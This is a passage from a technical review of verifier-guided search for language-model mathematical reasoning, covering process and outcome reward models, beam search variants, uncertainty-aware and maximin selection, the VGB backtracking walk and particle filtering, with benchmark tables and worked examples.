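Difficulty had a less consistent effect. Within MATH, harder problems required more frequent checks. But on 90 AIME problems, which are harder still, all the generators tended to do better with fewer checks at medium and large budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that AIME rewards broader exploration, or that the PRM's scores are less useful there. If the second explanation is right, frequent checks help on hard problems only as long as the verifier can still judge them.

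They also chose g separately for each difficulty level and budget, using 250 other MATH problems. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500.

| Solutions per problem | Best-of-N | Beam search | Adjusted g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 90.1% |
| 128 | 87.4% | 89.3% | 90.1% |
| 256 | 87.2% | 88.8% | 90.4% |

The adjusted search used 51% to 59% of beam search's computing time. It solved 4 to 16 more of the 500 problems, so the saving in time is the more convincing result. Ordinary beam search was slightly behind best-of-N with 64 solutions and ahead with 128 and 256, the reverse of the trend Snell and colleagues found. The point at which beam search stops helping varies between pairs of models.

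Much of the benefit of a larger g could come simply from cutting paths less often and generating less text that the search then discards. Chen and colleagues instead interpret a larger g as a more meaningful "thinking step" for the verifier to judge. However, alternatives that continue the same path still differ by only one step when the verifier compares them, whatever the value of g.

Their results partly support the advice to improve the verifier first. With a large budget, a 7-billion-parameter verifier that checked every second step led to higher accuracy than a 1.5-billion-parameter one that checked every step, while generating more alternatives per path improved accuracy little. But even a good verifier can only select from the steps that the generator writes, and when they divided a fixed budget between the two models, beam search did better with a large generator and a small verifier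 than the other way round.

*PRM-BAS* starts the search with a wide beam and narrows it as the solution gets longer, which suits a verifier whose early scores are its least reliable.

### Long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models write long solutions in which they try ideas, detect mistakes and start again. A wrong step does less damage if the generator can correct it later, but longer solutions also give a search many more chances to discard a valid path.

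The value-guided search by Wang, Zhou and colleagues shows that guidance can still work. With a budget of 64 solutions and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it reached an average accuracy of 45.7% on four sets of competition problems, and it made better use of additional computing time than best-of-N or majority voting. It also prunes less often because it compares blocks of text instead of single steps. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) also reports higher accuracy and much shorter waiting times from dropping weak solutions early. Its method identifies them from the generator's internal activations, because the generator's stated confidence and the similarity between texts proved unreliable.

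In *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results of PRM-guided beam search on long reasoning to declining step quality. They propose stopping the search where quality peaks, which they locate using z-scores. A z-score measures how many standard deviations a score lies above or below an average, in this case the average of nearby PRM scores. If nearby steps average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a step that scores 0.70 has a z-score of −2.

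This method did better than ordinary PRM-guided search and methods without a PRM on several mathematics benchmarks and with models of different sizes. Z-scores cancel out a constant error, so the peak still appears in the right place if the PRM overrates every step of a solution by the same amount. But if the PRM increasingly overrates later steps, the search will continue for too long.

Quality may also appear to decline with length because of differences in problem difficulty. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) points out that models tend to finish easy problems early and correctly, so the solutions still running after a long time are mostly for harder problems. Average quality would then fall with length even if no individual solution got worse.

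*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) interrupted reasoning models at random points and found that correct answers later turned into wrong ones more often than random variation in the generated text could explain. It also compared ten early-stopping methods on five models and eight tasks, and their performance varied by model and task.

A prediction of final success isn't enough to decide when to stop. Suppose two unfinished solutions each have an 80% chance of ending correctly if continued. If answering now would be right 90% of the time for the first but only 30% for the second, it is better to stop the first and continue the second. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* therefore treats stopping as a comparison between the chance of being right now and the chance of ending correctly. An outcome value model, as usually trained, estimates only the chance of ending correctly,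 so it would give both solutions the same score.

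## Choosing the surviving paths by something other than top score

A search can avoid some selection failures by changing how it uses the scores, even with the same verifier and number of checks. Ordinary beam search keeps the b highest-scoring paths, which is the best rule only if the scores are accurate. Researchers have tried selecting paths partly at random, finishing each path before judging it, estimating how reliable each score is, and favouring paths that differ from one another.

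### Drawing paths at random

The simplest change is to draw the survivors at random, with better odds for higher scores. If candidate $i$ has score $v_i$, the probability of drawing it first is

$$\frac{\exp(v_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/\tau)},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how much the scores matter. The table applies this formula to the eight first steps of the cookie problem, whose scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.11. Four of the eight were valid.

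| Temperature | Chance of drawing the top-scored step | Chance of drawing the lowest-scored step | Chance that the first draw is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | 0.03% | 70% |
| 1 | 16% | 8% | 55% |
| 10 | 12.9% | 12.0% | 51% |

At a temperature of 10, the scores hardly matter, and the draw is almost uniform.

Yu and colleagues tested this rule on searches guided by an outcome value model (OVM), with DeepSeekMath 7B as the generator, b = 8 and K = 64. They measured how often the selection kept at least one valid path. They also tested a second rule, in which the generator completes each candidate once. The OVM gives the partial path a score $v$ and the finished solution a score $r$, and the search ranks the candidate by $\lambda r + (1-\lambda)v$. The table shows the gain over ordinary selection in percentage points.

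| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, held out | Level 5, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, temperature 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random, temperature 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Random, temperature 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| One completion, λ = 0.5 | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| One completion, λ = 0.75 | +1.4 | −0.3 | +3.0 | +2.2 |
| One completion, λ = 1 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

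In all four settings, eight paths sampled at a temperature of 10 included a valid one more often than the OVM's eight highest-scoring paths did. Sampling at this temperature is almost random, since OVM scores lie roughly between 0 and 1 and even the best candidate is only about 10% more likely to be drawn first than the worst. Scarcity alone therefore can't explain why selection failures cluster at steps with few valid paths, because it affects a random draw just as much, so the OVM's ranking must have made things worse.

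The OVM's scores may still be useful, because measuring how often at least one valid path survives favours varied selections. Suppose 16 of 64 candidates are valid. Eight random picks include at least one valid path 91.5% of the time, but only two on average. A verifier whose eight picks are all valid 85% of the time and all invalid otherwise keeps at least one valid path less often, but it keeps 6.8 on average. If the OVM's top-scoring paths are near-copies of one another, they will tend to be valid or invalid together.

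Selecting paths almost at random throughout a search would lose the benefit of the verifier. In the earlier example where 11% of ten-step solutions are correct, eight independent samples include at least one correct solution about 60% of the time. A search that selects at random also ends with 11% correct solutions on average, but many of its solutions share early steps, so it is usually less likely to end with at least one correct solution. It also generates about eight times as much text as the independent samples.

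A lower temperature keeps more of the verifier's guidance, and at 0.1 the gains were still 2.8 points on MATH and 8.7 on held-out Level 4. Yu and colleagues measured these gains one selection at a time and did not report the final coverage of a search with random selection throughout, so the best temperature for a complete search is unknown. It probably depends on how reliable the verifier is. On GSM8K, where the OVM worked best, a temperature of 10 gained no more than 0.1.

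### Finishing a path before judging it

Completing each path once helped less than random selection on MATH and both held-out levels, and it takes much more computation. In a ten-step solution, a candidate at the first step needs nine more steps to reach an answer, a candidate at the second needs eight, and so on. In total, the generator writes 55 steps for every 10 it would write in an ordinary search.

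The idea is still reasonable, because verifiers tend to score finished solutions more reliably than early steps. The best results came with λ = 1, which ignores the partial path's score. But the same OVM scores the finished solutions. If it could reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the search would keep a valid path whenever any of the 64 completions succeeded, and could then stop with the answer. The gain on MATH was only 1.7 points, which suggests that the OVM often ranks wrong finished solutions above right ones.

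One completion is also a small sample. Suppose one path leads to the right answer 60% of the time and another 30% of the time. With one completion from each, even a perfect judge of final answers would rank the worse path higher 12% of the time and score the two equally 46% of the time.

GPRM, a process reward model (PRM), uses completions differently. It reads the later steps before judging a step, but judges only that step, so a later mistake need not count against a sound step. Zhang and colleagues used it in a greedy search.

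1. The generator writes eight complete solutions that all begin with the steps chosen so far.
2. GPRM judges the next step of each one, using the text that follows as evidence.
3. The search adds a step that GPRM judged correct and discards the rest of the text.
4. The process repeats from the longer path until the solution is finished.

GPRM gives a verdict of correct or incorrect, so this search doesn't need a fine ranking. It also keeps only one path, so a single wrong verdict can make the search fail.

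With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the generator, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0% when the 4-billion-parameter GPRM could read the later text and 48.6% when it could not. Access to this text increased total tokens per problem by 71.7%, from about 152,000 to 262,000, and waiting time from 17.7 to 25.2 seconds. The token total grew much less than the generator's own output would, presumably because it includes everything GPRM reads and writes.

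The 6.4-point gain shows that later text helps GPRM choose steps, but a comparison with best-of-8 gives the search weaker support. Greedy search averaged 55.0% accuracy with both the 4-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter versions of GPRM, compared with 50.1% and 51.0% respectively when GPRM chose among eight finished solutions. Most of this lead comes from AMC 2023, a competition set of only 40 problems, which the table separates from the other five benchmarks.

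| Verifier | Method | AMC 2023 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPRM, 4B | Best-of-8 | 63.0% | 47.3% |
| | Greedy search | 85.0% | 49.0% |
| GPRM, 14B | Best-of-8 | 64.2% | 48.4% |
| | Greedy search | 87.5% | 48.6% |

On the other five, the larger GPRM's search scores almost the same as best-of-8. The search also generates far more text. Its first step requires eight complete solutions, and a ten-step problem requires as much text as 44 complete solutions, so a fair test on such a problem would compare the search with best-of-44.

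GPRM still did better than other PRMs in the same kind of search. R-PRM, the strongest of the others, averaged 49.4% across all six benchmarks and 45.2% without AMC 2023. However, R-PRM scored partial paths, so the generator had to write much less text during its search.

Snell and colleagues found that looking ahead by up to three steps usually did worse than other methods for the same amount of generated text. GPRM's results show that later text can help a verifier trained to use it, but they don't show that completing every candidate is the best use of computing time.

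### Scores with a range of plausible values

Random selection treats all scores as equally doubtful. A more selective rule would rely on the verifier's scores for familiar paths and choose more randomly among unfamiliar ones. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, replace the OVM's single score with a distribution of plausible values. A wide distribution means the path's value is uncertain.

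The search then chooses paths by Group Thompson Sampling, which draws a random value from each candidate's distribution and favours the candidates with the highest draws. A path with a mediocre average but a wide distribution sometimes gets one of the highest draws, while a path with a low average and a narrow distribution almost never does. A path's chance of surviving therefore depends on how likely it is to be the best, according to the model's estimates.

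*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a MATH problem in which the *Math-Shepherd* PRM scored a step with a calculation error at 0.85 and a correct step at 0.76. The estimated variance was 0.032 for the wrong step's score and 0.001 for the correct step's (standard deviations of about 0.18 and 0.03). Selection by top score always ranks the wrong step first. If each step were instead ranked by a random draw from a normal distribution with its score as the mean and its estimated variance, the correct step would rank first about 31% of the time.

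On GSM8K with 16 solutions, Group Thompson Sampling reached 90.5% coverage, compared with 85.8% for ordinary guided search and 90.8% for repeated sampling. It covered about 62 more of the 1,319 test problems than ordinary guided search, but about four fewer than repeated sampling, which uses no verifier and generates much less text. At this budget, the improved search therefore offers no advantage to someone who can perfectly judge the final solutions.

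Yu and colleagues also acknowledged in February 2025 that uncertainty alone was not effective on MATH. A later version of the work, under a new title, extends the experiments to MATH and to unfamiliar problems. The early attempt may have failed because uncertainty helps reveal an error only when the model's score distribution is wide. If the training labels led an OVM to overrate a certain kind of step, it may give those steps high scores with narrow distributions, and the random draws will rarely change their rank.

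### Scoring doubtful paths again

Song and colleagues estimate uncertainty without training a new verifier. They use Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random part of the PRM's network each time it scores a path. If the score changes a lot between passes, the path is probably unlike those in the PRM's training data. In a preliminary test with two PRMs, two generators and 50 problems from MATH500, scores varied much more on solutions from a generator whose style differed from the PRM's training data.

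Their search has four stages at each step.

1. The PRM scores every candidate several times. The search calculates the average and the spread, and labels candidates with a large spread as uncertain.
2. If an uncertain candidate's average, plus an allowance for optimism, comes close to that of the best reliable candidate, the PRM scores it more often.
3. The search updates the averages.
4. Each path receives a share of the next continuations that grows with its average score.

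The last stage uses a rule from REBASE, an earlier method. A path with a slightly lower score gets fewer continuations but isn't necessarily dropped, so the rule is less strict than the cutoff in ordinary beam search.

Extra scoring takes little time compared with writing more candidates. On Song and colleagues' hardware, the generator took 571 milliseconds to write a step and the PRM took 32 milliseconds to score one, so about 18 scores took as long as one new step. Accuracy hardly improved beyond seven initial scores per candidate.

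Song and colleagues also trained a small controller by reinforcement learning to adjust the thresholds and budgets during the search. They tested five instruction-tuned generators with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and three PRMs on MATH500 and the 2024 AIME, using budgets of 4 to 256 solutions. They report consistently higher accuracy than best-of-N, beam search and REBASE at equal computing time. The comparison with REBASE is the most informative because it distributes continuations in the same way but uses ordinary scores. Repeated scoring therefore seems to improve accuracy beyond the effect of the softer cutoff.

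They support the method with two theorems. If a search relies on single scores, and each of its $T$ steps includes an unfamiliar path with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected chance of success falls by at least

$$T\,\varepsilon\,\rho\,\Delta,$$

where $\rho$ is the minimum chance of a wrong choice at such a step and $\Delta$ the minimum damage that a wrong choice does. The loss grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the search averages more and more scores as it goes on, the loss is at most of the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt{T\ln T}$. Going from 10 steps to 40 multiplies the first loss by 4 and the second limit by about 2.5.

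The second theorem assumes that the scores are right on average, so it doesn't apply to a PRM that overrates a path in every version that dropout produces. Averaging those scores only gives the wrong value more precisely. Buvanesh and colleagues found that this kind of bias accounted for most of the remaining error when language models judged solutions repeatedly. The theorem covers errors that averaging can remove, but we don't know what share of a PRM's errors these are.

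The allowance for optimism also does less than its name suggests. It equals $\sqrt{2\ln t/k}$ at step $t$, where $k$ is the number of times the PRM has scored the path, so it doesn't depend on how much the scores vary. In the theorem, the PRM scores every candidate at a step the same number of times. They all receive the same allowance, which therefore can't change their order, and the improvement comes from averaging the scores.

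Whether optimism helps depends on which kind of error is more common, because a measure of uncertainty estimates how far a score may be off but not in which direction. Optimism can keep a valid path that scores low because it is unfamiliar. In the example with the calculation error, however, the uncertain path was the wrong one, and optimism would have raised its score further.

### When the estimate of uncertainty fails

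*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* tests a method that shares a name with Song and colleagues' but works differently. It uses a separate uncertainty model and generates more continuations where that model rates the PRM's scores as unreliable. The method never beat ordinary beam search. With reasoning models, it fell further behind as the computing budget grew, even though the uncertainty model had done well on data similar to its training data.

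The paper attributes this to the distribution shift caused by selecting high-scoring paths during search. The uncertainty model was trained on ordinary solutions, so it may misjudge the overrated paths as badly as the PRM does, and testing it on ordinary solutions doesn't reveal the problem.

An uncertainty model can do well in testing and still miss enough overrated paths to mislead the search. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 candidate paths are badly overrated and the model detects 90 of them. If the search avoids the paths it flags, the 10 undetected ones remain and can take the top places in the ranking. With ten times as many candidates and the same rates, 100 overrated paths go undetected, which is more than enough to fill an ordinary beam.

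Writing more continuations where the PRM is unreliable may also lead the search to choose worse paths, even if the uncertainty estimates are correct. Suppose continuations of a familiar path have a true value of 0.6 and scores with a noise standard deviation of 0.05, while those of an unfamiliar path have a true value of 0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. With four continuations each, the highest score averages 0.65 for the familiar path and 0.60 for the unfamiliar one. If the search writes 16 continuations of the unfamiliar path because its scores are uncertain, their highest score averages 0.68, and the worse path now tends to win. Additional candidates make a large overestimate more likely, whereas scoring the same candidates again would have reduced the noise.

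This difference may partly explain why Song and colleagues obtained better results. Their method spends its extra budget for doubtful paths mainly on rescoring them, and it takes its uncertainty estimate from the PRM itself. They also tested only instruction-tuned generators, so their results don't contradict the decline with reasoning models. But the two papers disagree about instruction-tuned generators, where one method beat beam search and the other only matched it.

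Why reasoning models suffered more is less clear. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* points to distribution shift in general. These models' long solutions may also give a search more chances to select for errors, and their false starts and corrections probably make their paths less like a PRM's training data.

### Keeping paths that differ

The remaining approach requires no estimate of how reliable each individual score is. It assumes that similar paths share errors, so that a beam of near-copies is a risky bet on one judgement. Joo and Klabjan turn this idea into a selection rule called maximin search. If the search can keep $m$ paths, it chooses the set that maximises

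$$J(q) = \sum_i q_i s_i \;-\; \tilde B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} q_i q_j K_{ij}},$$

where $q_i$ is 1 if the set includes path $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $s_i$ is the path's PRM score. $K_{ij}$ measures how similar two paths are. It is 1 for identical paths and approaches 0 for very different ones. The first term is the total score, and the second is a penalty for similarity. If $\tilde B$ is zero, the rule is ordinary beam search.

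Suppose the search must keep two of three paths. The first scores 0.90. The second scores 0.88 and is a near-copy of the first, with a similarity of 0.95. The third scores 0.75 and has a similarity of 0.1 to the first. The two near-copies have a total score of 1.78 and a penalty of $1.97\tilde B$, while the first and third paths have a total score of 1.65 and a penalty of $1.48\tilde B$. Once $\tilde B$ exceeds about 0.26, the search keeps the more varied pair.

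The penalty matters more as the beam grows. It is $16\tilde B$ for 16 copies of one path but only $4\tilde B$ for 16 unrelated paths, because unrelated errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction.

The name comes from a worst-case theorem by Joo and Klabjan. If the PRM's error varies smoothly between similar paths and its overall size has a known limit, the penalty equals the largest total error the chosen set could have. $J$ is therefore the lowest true total consistent with the scores, and the search maximises this minimum.

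In practice, the method has to estimate both similarity and the size of the errors. It measures similarity by the angle between the PRM's internal representations of two paths. The PRM's errors are unknown on a new problem, so the method sets $\tilde B$ using how much the PRM's scores vary from step to step within each path, which Joo and Klabjan describe as a heuristic. A PRM that gives every step of a wrong path 0.95 would look reliable by this measure, and the penalty would be too small.

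Finding the best set exactly is impractical, since there are nearly 500 trillion ways to choose 16 paths out of 64. The algorithm builds a set by repeatedly picking at random among the paths that would improve the objective most. It then swaps paths in and out as long as this helps, up to 30 swaps. It repeats this for several simplified versions of the objective and keeps the set with the highest $J$. With 16 candidates, the procedure adds only 0.27% to the running time.

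### How much maximin search gains

Joo and Klabjan tested two small generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, with a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM from the Skywork series. At a budget of N, best-of-N sampled N complete solutions, and both guided searches kept N/4 paths and generated four continuations of each, so the methods produced roughly equal amounts of text.

| Generator | Test set | N | Best-of-N | Ordinary guided search | Maximin search |
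|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 16 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| | | 64 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| | MATH500 | 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| | | 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GSM8K | 16 | 89.3% | 88.9% | 89.8% |
| | | 64 | 89.6% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| | MATH500 | 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| | | 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Maximin search beat ordinary guided search in seven of the eight rows, by an average of 1.9 points over all eight. The improvement from 66.4% to 70.2% on MATH500 amounts to 19 problems. Maximin search also beat best-of-N in every row, by an average of 1.6 points, while ordinary guided search averaged slightly below best-of-N. Several of the leads over best-of-N are very small, and the 0.4-point lead for Phi on MATH500 with N = 16 is only two problems. But chance is a less likely explanation because maximin search beat best-of-N in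 all eight rows.

The 2024 and 2025 AIME exams add little evidence, since each has only 30 problems. Maximin search tied with best-of-N in all four comparisons with Qwen and in one of four with Phi. For Phi on the 2024 exam with N = 64, the paper's discussion gives 6.7% for ordinary guided search and 13.3% for maximin search, but its results table gives 7.8% and 8.9%. The difference in the table amounts to one correct answer over three runs of 30 problems.

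These small exams also dominate the paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 17% to 35% over ordinary guided search. Going from 8.9% to 16.7% on an AIME exam counts as an 88% improvement, while going from 72.4% to 76.8% on MATH500 counts as 6%. Averaging the table's relative gains over the four test sets gives 3% to 28%, depending on the generator and the budget. The percentage-point gains on GSM8K and MATH500 are a better guide to what the method can do.

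Maximin search also lost less accuracy than ordinary guided search when Joo and Klabjan added random noise to the PRM's scores. With a standard deviation of 1, maximin search solved about 1 fewer of the 100 problems (a 1.4% drop in accuracy), while ordinary guided search solved about 9 fewer. With a standard deviation of 3, maximin search solved about 4 fewer (a 5.4% drop) and ordinary guided search about 12 fewer. The noise was independent for each path, so the method helped even with errors that similar paths don't share.

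Tests on the same 100 problems suggest that the method's details matter. The full version solved 79%. Removing the swaps lowered this to 77%, and measuring similarity by ordinary distance instead of angle lowered it to 74%, below the 76% the paper reports for ordinary guided search. Fixed values of $\tilde B$ gave between 71% and 78%. With so few problems, differences of two or three points could easily be chance, but a poor choice of similarity measure or penalty could plausibly cancel the benefit.

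Maximin search's lead over unguided beam search was largest, at 8.0 points, when the generator's sampling temperature was low, and fell to 4.0 points at the highest temperature tested. Joo and Klabjan suggest that a low temperature produces more near-copies, so the penalty has more to correct. If so, making the generator write more varied steps could also provide some of the benefit.

The results are consistent with the success of nearly random selection. Both rules spread the survivors over more of the candidates, but maximin search still uses the scores. Researchers have not compared the two directly. Joo and Klabjan measured final-answer accuracy, not how often a valid path survived each step, so their gains may also come partly from choosing from a more varied set of finished solutions.

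A preference for variety can save only paths whose scores are fairly close to the top. In the three-path example, if $\tilde B$ is 0.3, the search keeps the third path at a score of 0.75, but at 0.55 it would drop that path and keep the two near-copies. The method also depends on the PRM representing different paths differently. If the PRM mis-scores a valid path because it fails to distinguish it from a common mistake, it may represent the two as similar, and the penalty then makes the search less likely to keep both.

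## Search methods that can undo a choice

Favouring variety makes beam search less likely to drop every valid path, but it still can't recover a path it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search and best-first search can return to an earlier point, though neither beat best-of-8 in Cinquin and colleagues' tests.

Erasing wrong steps saves work for the same reason that checking every letter saved work for the typing monkey. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) consider a generator that gets each step right half the time and can't repair a wrong one. If it erases each wrong step and tries again, a 30-step solution takes about 60 steps. If it writes whole solutions from scratch, it needs about a billion attempts.

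This saving requires detecting a wrong step immediately. Azarmehr and colleagues prove that a search with exact scores for how much work remains from every partial path never needs to undo more than the latest step, so a search needs to go back further only when its scores are wrong.

### How a small error grows

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, study searches whose scores are slightly wrong. Their goal is to return only correct solutions, in the same relative proportions as the generator produces them. A search can do this if it has the true value of every partial path, which is the chance that the generator will finish that path correctly. It draws each next step with probability proportional to the generator's probability for that step times the value of the resulting path. The rest of this section calls this step-level sampling.

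In their example, a generator writes strings of $H$ letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability, and a string is correct if it contains no c. Correct strings should therefore contain a and b equally often on average. Suppose the verifier overrates every path that ends in a by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. Step-level sampling then picks a with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$ instead of one half. Over the whole string, this adds about $\varepsilon H/4$ extra a's, while the standard deviation of their number is about $\sqrt{H}/2$. Measured in standard deviations, the shift is

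$$\frac{\varepsilon H/4}{\sqrt{H}/2} = \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{H}}{2}.$$

With an error of 10%, a string of 100 letters has 52.4 a's on average instead of 50, a shift of half a standard deviation. A string of 10,000 letters has 5,238 on average instead of 5,000, a shift of nearly five standard deviations, so the actual and intended distributions hardly overlap.

Every string in this example is still correct, because the verifier assigns zero to any path containing a c. The error distorts the mix of solutions, which doesn't matter to someone who needs only one right answer.

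A second example is closer to a selection failure. The verifier's score is one step late, so each path gets the score it deserved before its latest step. All the candidates at a step then have the same score, and the verifier can't help choose among them. The score at the next step shows whether the choice was good, but a search that only moves forward can't use that information.

### A walk that can erase steps

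Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, a search method that can undo earlier steps. It treats partial paths as nodes in a tree that starts from an empty path and ends in complete solutions, and it searches by taking a random walk on this tree.

1. The option of erasing the latest step gets a weight equal to the current path's score.
2. Each possible next step gets a weight equal to the generator's probability for it, multiplied by the score of the longer path.
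3. The walk picks one of these options with probability proportional to its weight.
4. The process repeats from the new path. From an empty page the walk can only add a step, and from a complete solution it can only erase one.

Suppose the current path scores 0.4 and has two equally likely next steps, which lead to scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The weights are 0.4 for going back, 0.3 for the first step and 0.1 for the second, so the walk goes back half the time. With exact scores, it always goes back half the time, because a path's value is the average of its continuations' values. If both continuations scored only 0.05, the walk would go back 89% of the time. Low scores further along a path therefore make the walk more likely to undo earlier steps.

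In the cookie problem, beam search kept only paths with the wrong total of 48. VGB could erase "48 in all" and write "4 × 24 = 96" instead.

### Why wrong scores along the way do not bias the result

Let $\pi(x)$ be the generator's probability of writing a partial path $x$ from scratch, and let $y$ be a path one step longer. If each weight is multiplied by the probability of the path where the walk currently is, moving forward from $x$ to $y$ has weight

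$$\pi(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)\,\hat V(y) = \pi(y)\,\hat V(y),$$

and moving back from $y$ to $x$ also has weight $\pi(y)\hat V(y)$. In the long run, the walk therefore crosses each branch equally often in both directions, and the time it spends at a path is proportional to the total weight of the branches that meet there.

A complete solution has only one branch, so the share of time the walk spends there is proportional to the solution's probability under the generator multiplied by its final score. If that score is exactly 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the walk visits correct solutions in the intended proportions, regardless of how the verifier scores partial paths. If the verifier underrates an opening, the walk enters it less often but is also slower to leave it.

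VGB generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends VGB to diffusion language models, which can hide a word again after revealing it.

### Conditions and cost

The main guarantee has two conditions. The search needs an exact check of final answers, and every partial path's score must be within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of its true value. The walk then needs a number of moves of the order of

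$$H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4,$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. It may stop at an unfinished path, so the search may have to repeat it about $H$ times, which raises the total to the order of $H^3$. A modified walk brings this back to $H^2$.

The square is typical of a random walk that goes back about as often as it goes forward. The walk is still far more efficient than repeated sampling on some problems. For strings of 100 letters, $H^2$ is 10,000, while a generator that picks letters at random would write about $4 \times 10^{17}$ strings for each one without a c. But errors in the scores multiply the bound by 16 if scores can be wrong by a factor of two, and by 10,000 if they can be wrong by a factor of ten. A score of zero for a valid path breaks the guarantee, because the walk can never enter that path.

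A second theorem drops the exact final check and requires only that the errors be small on average over correct solutions. Its bound grows with $H^5$, and its guarantee is weaker. VGB gives most correct solutions at least a minimum fraction of their intended probability, and this fraction shrinks as solutions get longer.

Ordinary training doesn't ensure even this weaker condition. It keeps the errors of an outcome value model (OVM) small only on average over the generator's own samples, where correct solutions may be very rare. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this kind of accuracy isn't enough.

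They also give an example in which the verifier's absolute errors are small. Suppose a generator writes 40 random binary digits and only one string is correct. A verifier that scores every path of up to 20 digits as zero is never off by more than about one in a million, because even the correct first 20 digits have only that chance of leading to the correct string. But the search then has no guidance in finding those 20 digits among about a million possibilities. On hard problems, an error that looks negligible in training can therefore make the only valid path indistinguishable from the wrong ones.

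### Can beam search fail with exact scores?

Rohatgi and colleagues also argue that beam search can fail even when every score is exact. One example uses strings of 20 binary digits, all equally likely. Any string that starts with 1 earns a reward of 1/512. A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise.

The average reward after a first digit of 0 is 1/1,024, half the reward after a 1, and these values stay the same through the first ten digits. A beam of up to 512 paths therefore drops every path that starts with 0, and the search ends with a reward of 1/512. A method that samples strings in proportion to their probability times their reward earns the full reward a third of the time.

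This example depends on partial rewards, so it doesn't apply to problems where an answer is either right or wrong. In those problems, a path's exact value is its chance of success, and any valid candidate scores above every invalid one. A beam search with exact values would always keep a valid path if the generator produced one. So when an OVM discards every valid path on GSM8K or MATH, the cause must be errors in its scores.

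### Brackets, test cases and a missing letter

Rohatgi and colleagues presented VGB at ICLR 2026 and tested it on short artificial tasks and constrained text. In practice, they stop the walk at the first complete solution, which saves time but can bias the results.

One task is to complete a bracket sequence so that every bracket closes in the right order. The generator was trained mostly on square brackets, and the test started from 16 round ones. The table shows results for 3,000 completions per method, without an exact final check.

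| Method | Correct | Different correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Step-level sampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Greedy search, 8 candidates | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Greedy search, 32 candidates | 92.6% | 1 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

VGB corrected most of the errors of step-level sampling and kept its variety. The momentum version, which tends to keep moving in the same direction, was much faster. Greedy search became less accurate with more candidates, and with 32 it found only one correct completion.

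For finding a single correct answer, however, greedy search with 8 candidates was more accurate than plain VGB and took about a third of the steps. With a perfect final check, step-level sampling would take even fewer steps. Three attempts take 51 steps and include a correct completion about 93% of the time.

Rohatgi and colleagues then added an exact final check and measured how closely each method matched the intended distribution of bracket positions. VGB came closer than step-level sampling for all 12 openings they tested, with an average error of 0.25 compared with 0.39. But generating whole completions until one is correct gives exactly the right distribution, and VGB took only about a third fewer steps than this simpler method (416 compared with 604).

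Backtracking helped find correct answers in a task designed to delay the verifier's feedback. The strings had 32 to 50 digits, and mistakes were much easier for the verifier to detect one digit later than immediately. Except early in the verifier's training, VGB found correct strings faster than step-level sampling, and its advantage grew with string length.

The other two tasks used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The first was to write test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the intended distribution of lengths better (an error of 69.8 instead of 92.2, about two standard errors apart), but the types of object and the variety of test cases were about the same. The second was to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e", which the model did in only 6 of 10,000 attempts. GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's text as more coherent than text from step-level sampling.

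None of this involves mathematical reasoning, so VGB's benefit on GSM8K and MATH is unproven. In the bracket task, the verifier's scores fell soon after an early mistake, which made the walk more likely to turn back. In the cookie problem, the continuations of "48 in all" still scored 0.79 and 0.76, so the walk might go back and forth for a long time before leaving that opening.

VGB could also need much more computation for reasoning steps. There are only a few kinds of bracket, but a reasoning step can be worded in countless ways, so VGB would have to sample candidates. In the tasks with Qwen2.5-0.5B, it sampled 32 for each move. A ten-step solution that took 100 moves would then require generating as much text as 320 complete solutions, unless the search reused earlier candidates.

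### Resampling partial paths

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) tested particle filtering, another sampling method, on mathematics in *Rollout Roulette*. They used it to avoid treating a verifier's scores as exact.

1. The search holds N partial paths, called particles, and the generator adds one step to each.
2. A process reward model (PRM) scores them.
3. The search draws N paths at random, with better odds for higher scores. It can draw the same path several times.
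4. The process repeats until the solutions are complete.

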